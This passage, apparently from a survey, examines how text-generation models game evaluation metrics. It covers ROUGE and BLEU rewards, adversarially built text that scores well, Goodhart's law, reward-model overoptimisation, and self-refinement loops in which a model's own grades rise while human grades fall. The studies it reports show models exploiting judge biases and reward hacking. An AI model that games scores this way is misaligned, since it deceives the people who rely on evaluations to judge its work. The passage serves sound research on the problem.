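Random guessing would agree about 50% of the time. ROUGE did somewhat better than that on the ordinary models' summaries, though on the larger model's summaries it did no better than choosing the longer text. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, it did no better than guessing.

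Those last pairs were harder to judge, since the labellers also agreed with one another less often. That probably explains part of the drop, but not all of it, because the reward model, the labellers and even summary length stayed above 50%.

When the models chose the most probable word at each step, those trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the ordinary ones. Yet labellers preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an ordinary model ten times its size. The feedback model's summaries had improved in ways that ROUGE doesn't measure. Gaming can't explain the gap between the ROUGE scores and the labellers' preferences, because nobody had trained this model to raise ROUGE.

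### High scores for worthless text

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, deliberately produced bad text, which in the experiments so far had been a side effect of trying to write good summaries. They built a system whose outputs nobody would accept as summaries and tested whether it could still score well on several popular metrics at once, including ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, an older metric that also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word.

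They compared the system with six well-known summarisers on the CNN/DailyMail test set. The first row of the table gives the highest score any of the six achieved on each metric.

| Text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best real summariser | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 41.2 | 88.85 |
| Worthless text | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

The worthless text came first on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and second on METEOR. On BERTScore, it scored higher than three of the six summarisers but lower than the best ones.

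These scores are averages over 11,490 articles, so a few lucky matches can't explain them. Some researchers had defended automatic metrics by arguing that, although the metrics misjudge individual summaries, a system would struggle to write bad text that scores well every time. Mu and Lim show that such a system can exist. Their result doesn't suggest that ordinary summarisers behave this way, and they point out that most are trained on the ordinary loss rather than on a metric.

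Anyone reading the output would quickly see that it was worthless, and some automatic checks would catch it too. A grammar-correction tool flagged more errors in the worthless text than in any of the real summaries. But a second check, which compares grammatical relations in the output with those in the reference, rated the worthless text above two of the six real summarisers. Oddly, the grammar tool also gave one of the weakest summarisers the second-best result.

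### Overlap rewards for large language models

The models in these early experiments were small, and the self-critical method relied on noisy estimates from single samples. Current language models write fluently before any such training begins, and newer methods compare several outputs at once. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one and converts the scores into advantages:

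- advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. A penalty for moving too far from the original model serves a similar purpose to the ordinary loss in the 2017 experiment.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with ROUGE-L as the reward to train two Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions. They tested the models on open-ended questions and writing tasks, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

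| Model | Before | After training on ROUGE-L | After imitating the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.21 | 2.62 | 2.57 |
| 3 billion parameters | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.59 |

Both models got worse, but the larger one declined only slightly, with nothing like the collapse in readability in 2019. Its share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6%, and its answers tended to be generic. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, it defined each one instead.

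Human ratings don't settle whether training improved the larger model, because the reported averages conflict. Four of the researchers rated the model's answers to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written them. The reported overall average rose from 3.21 to 3.31. With 50 prompts from each of the three datasets, however, the averages reported for each dataset work out to a fall from 3.27 to 3.20.

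ROUGE-L itself rose by only about 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak to teach the model much. GRPO may add another problem because it divides by the spread of the scores for each prompt. Four answers with ROUGE-L scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26 therefore get exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. If small differences in ROUGE between answers to one prompt are mostly noise, GRPO updates the model on that noise as strongly as it would on large differences.

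#### When an overlap reward helped

The best evidence for such rewards comes from BLEU, the overlap score from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of an output's runs of one to four words appear in the reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward in GRPO and compared it with a reward model trained on human preferences. They gave both methods the same 5,000 prompts, chosen because the original model's answers had especially low BLEU scores. The table shows average results on four tests of instruction following, graded by a language model.

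| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. It worked almost as well as training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, and slightly better on Llama. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement didn't come merely from running GRPO.

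Human judgements broadly agreed with the automatic grades. Two of the researchers, who hadn't seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model. One judged the BLEU-trained version at least as good as the version trained with a reward model 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so they support the view that the two versions were roughly equal rather than that the BLEU-trained one was better. The BLEU-trained model was also more factually accurate on two of three sets of questions and about equal on the third.

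After training, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller one 52%. Chang and colleagues doubt that this was gaming the metric, because the word opens fewer than 1% of the references and so would seldom raise the BLEU score. They think GRPO amplified a tendency the models already had.

ROUGE wasn't the reward in these main experiments, but Chang and colleagues report that a reward combining BLEU and ROUGE can match BLEU alone. ROUGE-L also agreed with human preferences about as often as BLEU did. The type of comparison may explain why ROUGE did better here than on Reddit summaries, where it did about as well as a coin toss. These pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, so many pairs probably included one clearly better answer. Even always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choices 65% of the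 time.

#### Why the two experiments came out differently

Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, good references and better training methods. Li and colleagues also had a modern model and GRPO, so the references are the most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies.

Both teams also trained models to imitate the references, which gives a rough test of whether the references were worth copying. In Li and colleagues' experiment, imitation lowered the larger model's grade from 3.59 to 2.59. Their references included casual answers from Reddit and outputs from an older OpenAI model, while the Qwen models had already had extensive instruction training. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, imitation improved all three models, which had started with little or no such training. In both studies, the overlap reward changed the models' performance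 in the same direction as imitation did.

This fits a score that measures closeness to a reference, since raising it should help a model that writes worse than the reference and can hurt one that writes better. The explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their metric, prompts and starting models. Still, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU's agreement with users depended on the quality of the references. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when its single reference came from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 60.9% of the time when it came from a very small Qwen model, which is worse than choosing the longer answer.

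Even the successful models scored well below the versions their developers had fully trained. The official instruction-following version of the larger Qwen model averaged 51.2 on the same tests, compared with 44.6 for the BLEU-trained one. An overlap reward may therefore bring a raw model closer to good examples with few resources, but these results don't show that it can improve a fully trained model.

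A system can also raise ROUGE without using reference texts in its reward. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) trains a model to produce outputs that agree with its other attempts at the same task. On XSum, a version of ROUGE-L rose from 0.361 to 0.419 for a Llama model, but only from 0.230 to 0.243 for a Mistral model. A gain like Llama's is somewhat better evidence than one from training on ROUGE itself, because the model could not learn what raises the score. Such a gain still shows only that the summaries share more words with the references.

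Recall is an especially risky reward, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found in a different task, training models to write critiques of answers. At first, the reward was recall, measured against human-written critiques. The model learned to write far too many critiques, so its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Using F1 instead didn't fully solve the problem, because after longer training the model began repeating the same critique. The researchers then told the scoring language model to check for repetition first.

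## Why do score and quality separate under optimisation?

A score can separate from quality in two ways. Picking the text with the highest score tends to pick one that the score overrates, so quality improves by less than the score suggests. This is unavoidable but fairly harmless. With enough optimisation, the highest scores may also go to an unusual kind of text that the score overrates badly, and then quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is more serious, and readability fell this way when researchers trained summarisers on ROUGE.

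### Goodhart's law and its variants

Both effects are examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms:

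- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Of 20 equally good summaries, one may have the highest ROUGE score only because it says "car", like the reference, where the others say "vehicle".
- **Extremal:** the score tracks quality among ordinary texts but not among texts with extreme scores. A few more names make a vague summary more informative, but a summary in which every third word is a name is hard to read.
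- **Causal:** someone raises the score in a way that bypasses quality. Well-researched articles tend to name more people because research turns up names. Inserting names into a poorly researched article raises its entity recall without improving the research.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different goal exploits the metric. If a publisher pays freelancers by entity coverage, they have a reason to end every summary with a list of names.

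These problems often occur together but call for different precautions. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post in which Garrabrant first described the four types, points out that the causal problem disappears if people only choose among existing options. An editor who picks the article with the most names from a pile may well get the best-researched one, but adding names to an article does not improve its research.

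Choosing from a set of candidate texts doesn't prevent the extremal problem if the set is large enough to contain some very odd ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this problem to extrapolating beyond the available data. The problem is hard to anticipate because the texts used to test a metric seldom include the extreme ones that optimisation will find.

### Why the best score overstates the gain

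Suppose each summary's score is its quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and that quality and error are each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The largest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If summary scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.41 points, a program that generates 16 summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one gains 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5 points, on average.

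To find how much of that gain is quality, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

- expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Quality and error have equal variance here, so they contribute equally to the differences between scores. Half of the gain, or 1.25 points, is therefore real improvement in quality.

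A team that reported a gain of 2.5 points would overstate the gain in quality by a factor of two. Choosing the summary with the highest score would still be the right policy, because the average gain in quality is positive and keeps growing as the program generates more summaries. On a single article, the chosen summary would be worse than an average one about 6% of the time.

Selecting by a weaker metric improves quality less. The correlation between score and quality in this model is 0.71. If it were 0.29, as Böhm and colleagues found for ROUGE-1, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates would still improve quality, but only by about 0.5 points.

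### How more selection can make a text worse

That reassuring result depends on the errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose a bug in the scoring software adds 100 points to one summary in 1,000, whatever its quality. The bug would seldom affect any of 16 candidates, but it would usually affect a few of 3,000, and one of those would win. The average gain in quality would then be only about 0.6 points, half the gain with 16 candidates.

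In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimisation depends on how often very large gaps between score and goal occur, that is, on the tail of the gap's distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising further is useless and strong when it is harmful.

The bug makes extra selection less useful, but it never makes the average result worse than a random summary. Selection can do worse than random only if the highest-scoring texts are worse than average. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three outputs and the score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Gans leaves the outputs abstract, so the descriptions in the table are illustrations.

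| Output | Probability | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre summary | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| String of key phrases | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Gans uses the example to explain training, but it also works for best-of-n selection:

- The string of key phrases wins if it appears at least once among the n outputs, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ.
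- The mediocre summary wins only if all n outputs are mediocre summaries, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ.
- The good summary wins in all other cases, with a probability of 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

For n = 10, these probabilities are 0.183, 0.001 and 0.816. The expected score is 0.183 × 0.64 + 0.001 × 0.48 + 0.816 × 0.62, which is about 0.62. The expected quality is 0.183 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.816 × 0.9, which is about 0.81.

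| n | Good summary wins | Key phrases win | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 67% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

At first, selection helps by eliminating the mediocre summary, and quality peaks at n = 4. After that, adding candidates mainly raises the chance that one of them is the string of key phrases. From n = 19 onwards, the selected output is worse on average than a single random output, although the score has risen at every step.

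A conventional test of the metric would not have revealed this problem. Score and quality correlate at 0.88 across the model's ordinary outputs, higher than in the normal model, where selection never does harm. An output that appears 2% of the time has little effect on a correlation, but it determines the result when a program chooses from 100 candidates.

The string of key phrases also scores only 0.02 higher than the good summary. If it scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, best-of-100 selection would almost always pick the good summary. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a small error at the top of the ranking can matter more than a large one in the middle.

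The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation of failures in real systems. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. ROUGE may also be unreliable on unusual outputs, because researchers measured its agreement with readers on ordinary summaries.

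### Measuring the amount of optimisation

To compare different amounts of optimisation, researchers measure how far a model's outputs have shifted from those of the original model, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide each output's probability after optimisation by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average the results over the outputs that the optimised model produces.

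For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on n, as long as there are no ties. Take a summary that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's outputs. It wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has a probability of u to the power n − 1. Any of the n candidates could be this summary, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning summaries gives:

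- distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

With the natural logarithm, the distance is 0 for n = 1, 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. For large n, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3, so best-of-n selection moves away from the original model slowly, even with many candidates.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used this distance to measure how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of outputs, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

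True quality rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results well:

- best-of-n selection: gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

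With best-of-n selection, quality peaks when d is α ÷ 2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25. The gain would be 0.99 with 16 candidates and 1.16 with 60,000. With these invented values, going well past the peak wastes a lot of computing but lowers quality only slightly.

The formulas also help distinguish the variants of Goodhart's law. In the normal model, the gain in quality is roughly proportional to d when n is large, so there is no β term and no peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term, and therefore the decline, mostly to extremal effects. They see regressional effects in the gap between α and the faster growth of the proxy score.

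Several other findings bear on how far a team can safely optimise:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, reward models did little better than chance.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.
- Reinforcement learning needed much more distance than best-of-n selection for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the two by proxy score instead, they looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.
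- A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping the training early. It didn't improve quality at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model, follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so a length penalty alone may not make a score safe to optimise.

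The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that it used another model's scores as the measure of true quality. The experiment can't reveal errors that this large reward model shares with the smaller ones, or differences between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered their language models too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models. That warning matters more now, because the survey by Wang and colleagues describes models that exploit the biases of the judges scoring them.

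#### What the 2026 re-examination changes

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a reward model safer to optimise against, but they found no simple rule for how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence a team allows, then:

- the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller

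When K is smaller than log M, this matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. Once K exceeds log M, the reward model doesn't contain enough information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting its errors. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n selection, the distance is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to M.

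The rule also implies that extra data has diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The square-root rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality with noise-free comparisons, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. It fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well as the rule, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy comparisons, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of slow growth.

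The theory assumes that quality is normally distributed, but the scores for the four prompts the researchers examined were skewed towards low values. They didn't use human raters or train a model by reinforcement learning. The law limits what is achievable but doesn't predict how far quality will fall when a team optimises too far, so the 2022 formulas remain useful for predicting the fall.

Neither set of results shows how far ROUGE or entity coverage can be optimised safely. These metrics don't learn from human comparisons, so collecting more comparisons can't make them safer to optimise.

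### Metrics that don't reward gaming

The example from Gans had a correlation of 0.88 and still failed under optimisation. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that a metric therefore needs two separate properties:

- A metric is *statistically aligned* if it correlates with human ratings.
- A metric is *strategically aligned* if it resists changes to a text that don't add information relevant to the task.

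A strategic writer, human or model, has no reason to game a strategically aligned metric, because tricks don't raise the score. To test for this property, Xu and colleagues damage a text, for instance by deleting every other sentence or compressing it to a tenth of its length, and check that its score falls. They also change a text without adding information, for instance by appending filler, rephrasing it or making its claims more extreme, and check that its score doesn't rise.

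They applied these tests to peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The correlations below are for the SummEval news summaries, averaged over the four aspects that experts rated.

| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Failed damage tests (of 37) | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.45 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.45 | 4 | 18 |
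| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.40 | 5 | 20 |
| BERTScore | 0.25 | – | – |
| Mutual information, by statement | 0.21 | 3 | 0 |
| Mutual information, whole text | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | – | – |
| BLEU | 0.10 | – | – |

The judges' scores match people's judgements most closely, but most of the manipulations raised those scores. The judges failed less often on the two summarisation datasets, where their only failures came from rephrased texts and GPT-5 mini had none.

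A higher score for a rephrased summary may also be correct. Xu and colleagues count any reward for rephrasing as a failure because they care about how much information a text conveys, but an editor might reasonably consider a clearer version with the same content an improvement.

The judges' scoring of superficial texts is harder to defend. When a model rewrote the news summaries using only the headline and first paragraph, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the rewrites about 0.28 standard deviations higher on average than the originals. For answers to medical questions written from similarly limited material, the increase was 1.18 standard deviations.

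#### Why mutual information is harder to game

Mutual information measures how much one text helps predict another. A summary that contains an article's facts helps predict what a reference summary of that article will contain. Rewriting the summary without consulting the article or the reference can't make it a better predictor on average, because the rewrite uses no new information. This is the data-processing inequality.

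Nobody can calculate the mutual information of two texts exactly, so Xu and colleagues estimate it with a language model. Their best version works in three steps:

1. It splits the reference into individual statements, and does the same with a reference for an unrelated task.
2. A language model checks which statements the text under evaluation supports.
3. The score is the support for statements from the right reference minus the support for statements from the unrelated one.

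Filler such as "this raises important questions" is likely to support both references equally, so it adds nothing to the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as an ordinary judge but resisted manipulation when Xu and colleagues used it inside this metric, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result.

A metric that gave every text the same score would pass every manipulation test, so passing them all doesn't show that a metric measures quality. The whole-text version comes close to such a metric, as it failed 15 of the 37 damage tests. The statement-level version detected most of the damage, but its correlation with human ratings on summaries was less than half that of the best judge. A team would have to accept a noisier measure of quality to get one that is harder to game.

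The theoretical guarantee is also weaker in practice. Even if the estimate of mutual information is never off by more than ε, a manipulation can raise the average score by up to 2ε, and the error may be larger for unusual texts. Xu and colleagues tried a fixed list of manipulations, but a model trained against the metric could discover others. They recommend testing metrics against an adversary that searches for ways to raise the score.

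The data-processing inequality also requires that whoever changes the text has no access to the reference. Best-of-n selection against a reference breaks this condition because the program uses the reference to choose the winner. The chosen summary can then share more information with the reference than the writer had about it, because one of many guesses happened to match.

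## Does a model that rewrites its own text against a score go wrong in the same way?

It can go wrong in the same way. In one experiment, a language model rewrote essays in response to its own grades, and those grades rose while human readers' grades eventually fell. Papers on newer rewriting systems report large gains, but the largest are usually measured with the same scores that guided the rewriting. Studies that use a separate evaluator or human readers still find real improvements, mainly when the feedback is about a specific omission.

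### How a loop optimises without training

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. A model writes a draft.
2. An evaluator, often the same model with a different prompt, scores the draft and explains what is wrong with it.
3. The model rewrites the draft with the score and the critique in its prompt.
4. The evaluator scores the new version, and the loop continues until the score is high enough or the rounds run out.

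The model's weights stay fixed while it revises the text, and each version depends on how the evaluator scored the last one. A change that raises the score tends to survive into the next draft, whether or not a reader would call it an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the result as convergence "to the judge, not the task", because the score is easiest to raise where the judge's scoring differs from what the task requires.

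In a rewriting loop, the model can aim at the score directly because the critique shows it why the draft lost points, whereas in best-of-n selection it writes every candidate without knowing its score. Some systems prompt the model to do this. LLM-ReSum, a summarisation system by Nguyen and colleagues, instructs the model to ensure that its revision "scores at least 4/5 on all dimensions".

Evaluation is also harder here than in an ordinary test, because the evaluator must distinguish versions that differ only slightly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined a loop that converts pictures of tables into HTML. When two outputs differed, the judge still gave them the same score in 37.5% to 49.1% of cases. The loop made the tables significantly worse on one dataset and made no clear difference on the other.

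### Rising grades for worse essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. One instance of a language model, the judge, graded each essay and wrote feedback. A second instance of the same model, the author, used the feedback to rewrite the essay. Each essay went through five rewrites. GPT-3.5 filled both roles in one set of runs, and GPT-4 filled both in the other.

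The judge and the author shared a rubric covering conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The judge graded each item from 1 to 10 and also gave an overall grade.

Pan and colleagues also hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities to grade the essays with the same rubric. Three of them graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites, so they couldn't reward an essay for fixing an earlier fault. An "offline" judge, the same model without the earlier conversation, also graded each version separately. Its grades didn't affect the rewriting.

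With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar grades. The judge's grades then rose well above the human grades and stayed high, while the human grades fell in the last round. Conventions was the only item on which both sets of grades kept rising. On the other items, human grades levelled off after one rewrite or declined in the last few rounds.

The offline judge's grades stayed close to the human ones. It was the same model grading the same essays, but it couldn't see the earlier rounds, so much of the inflation seems to come from the conversation. ROUGE, by contrast, overrates a bad text every time it scores it. Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge, being the same model, drift towards text that both misjudge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge is the same model too.

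They also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, either one or three:

- When both saw the same number, the judge's grades clearly diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one.
- When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Sharing the same history therefore seems to matter more than how long that history is. But each combination had only 23 essays, so a real difference could exist without being statistically significant.

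GPT-4's grades were also inflated, but by less, and the human grades rose in the later rounds. A more capable model may be less prone to the problem, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Pan and colleagues never used different models as author and judge, so they couldn't test whether that would help.

One of their sample essays, about a student who leads a choral speaking team, shows how the grades responded to each rewrite. The first rewrite mostly paraphrases the original, but the grade for details rose from 5 to 8. The second changes heavy rain to "torrential rain" and adds two sentences of general reflection on leadership, and the grade for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third is identical to the second, but the grade for details fell from 9 to 7.

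### When the guiding score is also the result

The group behind LLM-ReSum also built a loop based on questions. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use a language model to check a summary in two ways:

- For coverage, it writes 6 to 12 questions about the source text and tries to answer them from the summary. The score is the share it can answer.
- For consistency, it writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary, answers them from both texts and compares the answers.

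The unanswered questions and the corrected facts then go into the rewriting prompt. If a summary of the bridge story omits the mayor, for example, the feedback might include "Who closed the bridge?"

Among patent summaries that started with coverage below 0.60, average coverage rose from 0.43 to 0.79, the headline gain of 84%. With nine questions, that would mean answering about seven instead of four. Among patent summaries that started with low consistency, the consistency score rose from 0.58 to 0.86, the headline gain of 47%.

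The module that guided the rewriting also produced these results. Its settings were almost deterministic, so it probably generated the same questions about the document before and after the rewrite. If so, the rewriting model had already been given the questions that determined its coverage score. The gain can still be real, since a summary that now names the mayor contains a fact it lacked before. But the higher score doesn't show whether the summary improved in ways the questions didn't cover.

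Three people checked the questions and answers, but nobody rated the revised summaries. The checkers found that 92% of the questions were about key information, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should include.

Selecting low-scoring summaries also makes the gains look larger, because the evaluator scored some of them too low by mistake and may not repeat the mistake on the rewrite. When the loop revised all summaries, coverage rose by 9% to 40%, depending on the dataset. On arXiv papers, coverage rose from 0.53 to 0.59, but consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

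#### A human check on the revisions

LLM-ReSum uses a language model to grade a summary's clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5. If any grade is below 4, the system rewrites the summary, up to three times. If no version passes, it returns the one whose lowest grade is highest.

Its headline gains, up to 33% for accuracy and 39% for coverage, again come from the loop's own evaluator. These are rises from 3.00 to 4.00 and from 3.00 to 4.17 among summaries with a low initial grade. The final averages are around 4 partly because the loop's stopping rule aims for grades of at least 4. Across all summaries, grades rose by 0.5% or less. The averages for CNN articles suggest that only about 2% of summaries started with a low grade.

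Nguyen and colleagues did ask people to compare the first and revised summaries of 90 documents, without revealing which was which. The raters preferred the revision in these shares of comparisons:

| Quality | Preferred the revision |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 97% |
| Accuracy | 62% |
| Clarity | 46% |
| Overall | 89% |

This is good evidence that the revisions added missing content, although their greater length could explain part of that result. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, and there is no sign that the revisions were generally clearer. Raters could also choose a tie, so the 46% doesn't mean that most of them found the first version clearer.

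The text of the report describes three graduate students as the raters, but the results table lists 29. The 89% preference is also hard to explain. The documents were a random sample, and if so few summaries trigger a rewrite, most pairs should have been identical unless the researchers forced a rewrite or chose the summaries differently. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often the system helps in ordinary use.

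### Guiding questions and held-out questions

A loop can test for narrow gains by keeping some questions out of the rewriting. Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech (2025), in *Chain of Summaries*, do this with a system that condenses web pages for language models to read:

1. A model summarises a document and tries to answer a set of guiding questions from the summary alone.
2. It rewrites the summary to answer some of the questions it got wrong, and repeats this for several rounds.
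3. A second set of questions determines which version to keep.
4. A third set, the held-out questions, tests that version.

The table shows results for two small models on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The score is the word-overlap F1 between each model's answers and the correct ones.

| Model and set-up | Guiding questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, first summary | 0.21 | 0.52 |
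| 1 round of 50 questions | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 5 rounds of 10 questions | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 rounds of 1 question | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first summary | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1 round of 50 questions | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 5 rounds of 10 questions | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 10 rounds of 1 question | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The two columns use different questions, so the changes within each column are more informative than the gap between them. After one round with 50 questions, Qwen's guiding score had more than doubled, but its held-out score had fallen by 0.09. Answering so many questions may have left less room for other facts in a short summary.

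The guiding score would also have led to the wrong set-up. Both models scored highest on the guiding questions with five rounds of ten, but highest on the held-out questions with ten rounds of one.

A gain in the guiding score sometimes comes with a similar gain in the held-out score. With GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA, the guiding score rose from 0.43 to 0.48 and the held-out score from 0.73 to 0.80. The final held-out score was higher than those for the full document (0.76) and Chain of Density (0.73). On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Qwen's guiding score rose from 0.36 to 0.59, but its held-out score rose only from 0.14 to 0.16.

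The main results use held-out questions, which makes them more convincing than the automatic gains of the other two systems. But the same model wrote and revised each summary and answered the questions from it, so its errors could affect every step, and no human raters confirmed the results. Brach and colleagues also say they used separate questions to choose which version of each summary to score, but their formula takes each summary's best round. If they applied that formula to the held-out questions, ten rounds had an unfair advantage over one. That advantage can't explain the drop after a single round.

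Brach and colleagues also meant their summaries for language models, and they deliberately didn't measure fluency. Their example about Sherlock Holmes is mostly a string of unconnected statements. One of them is wrong, because Holmes doesn't return from the dead in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*.

### What feedback can fix

The best evidence for rewriting loops comes from tests in which one model gives the feedback and another gives the final score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one model wrote feedback on an answer, a second revised the answer once, and an independent model graded the result. The average grade rose in all eight set-ups, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. One of the two feedback models came from the same family as the grader, but the other produced larger gains in every matched comparison, so being related to the grader can't explain the improvement.

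*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) partly separated feedback from scoring when revising summaries. It used the same automatic evaluator for both, but ran it on a Llama model to give feedback and on GPT-4o to score the revisions.

| Feedback about | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
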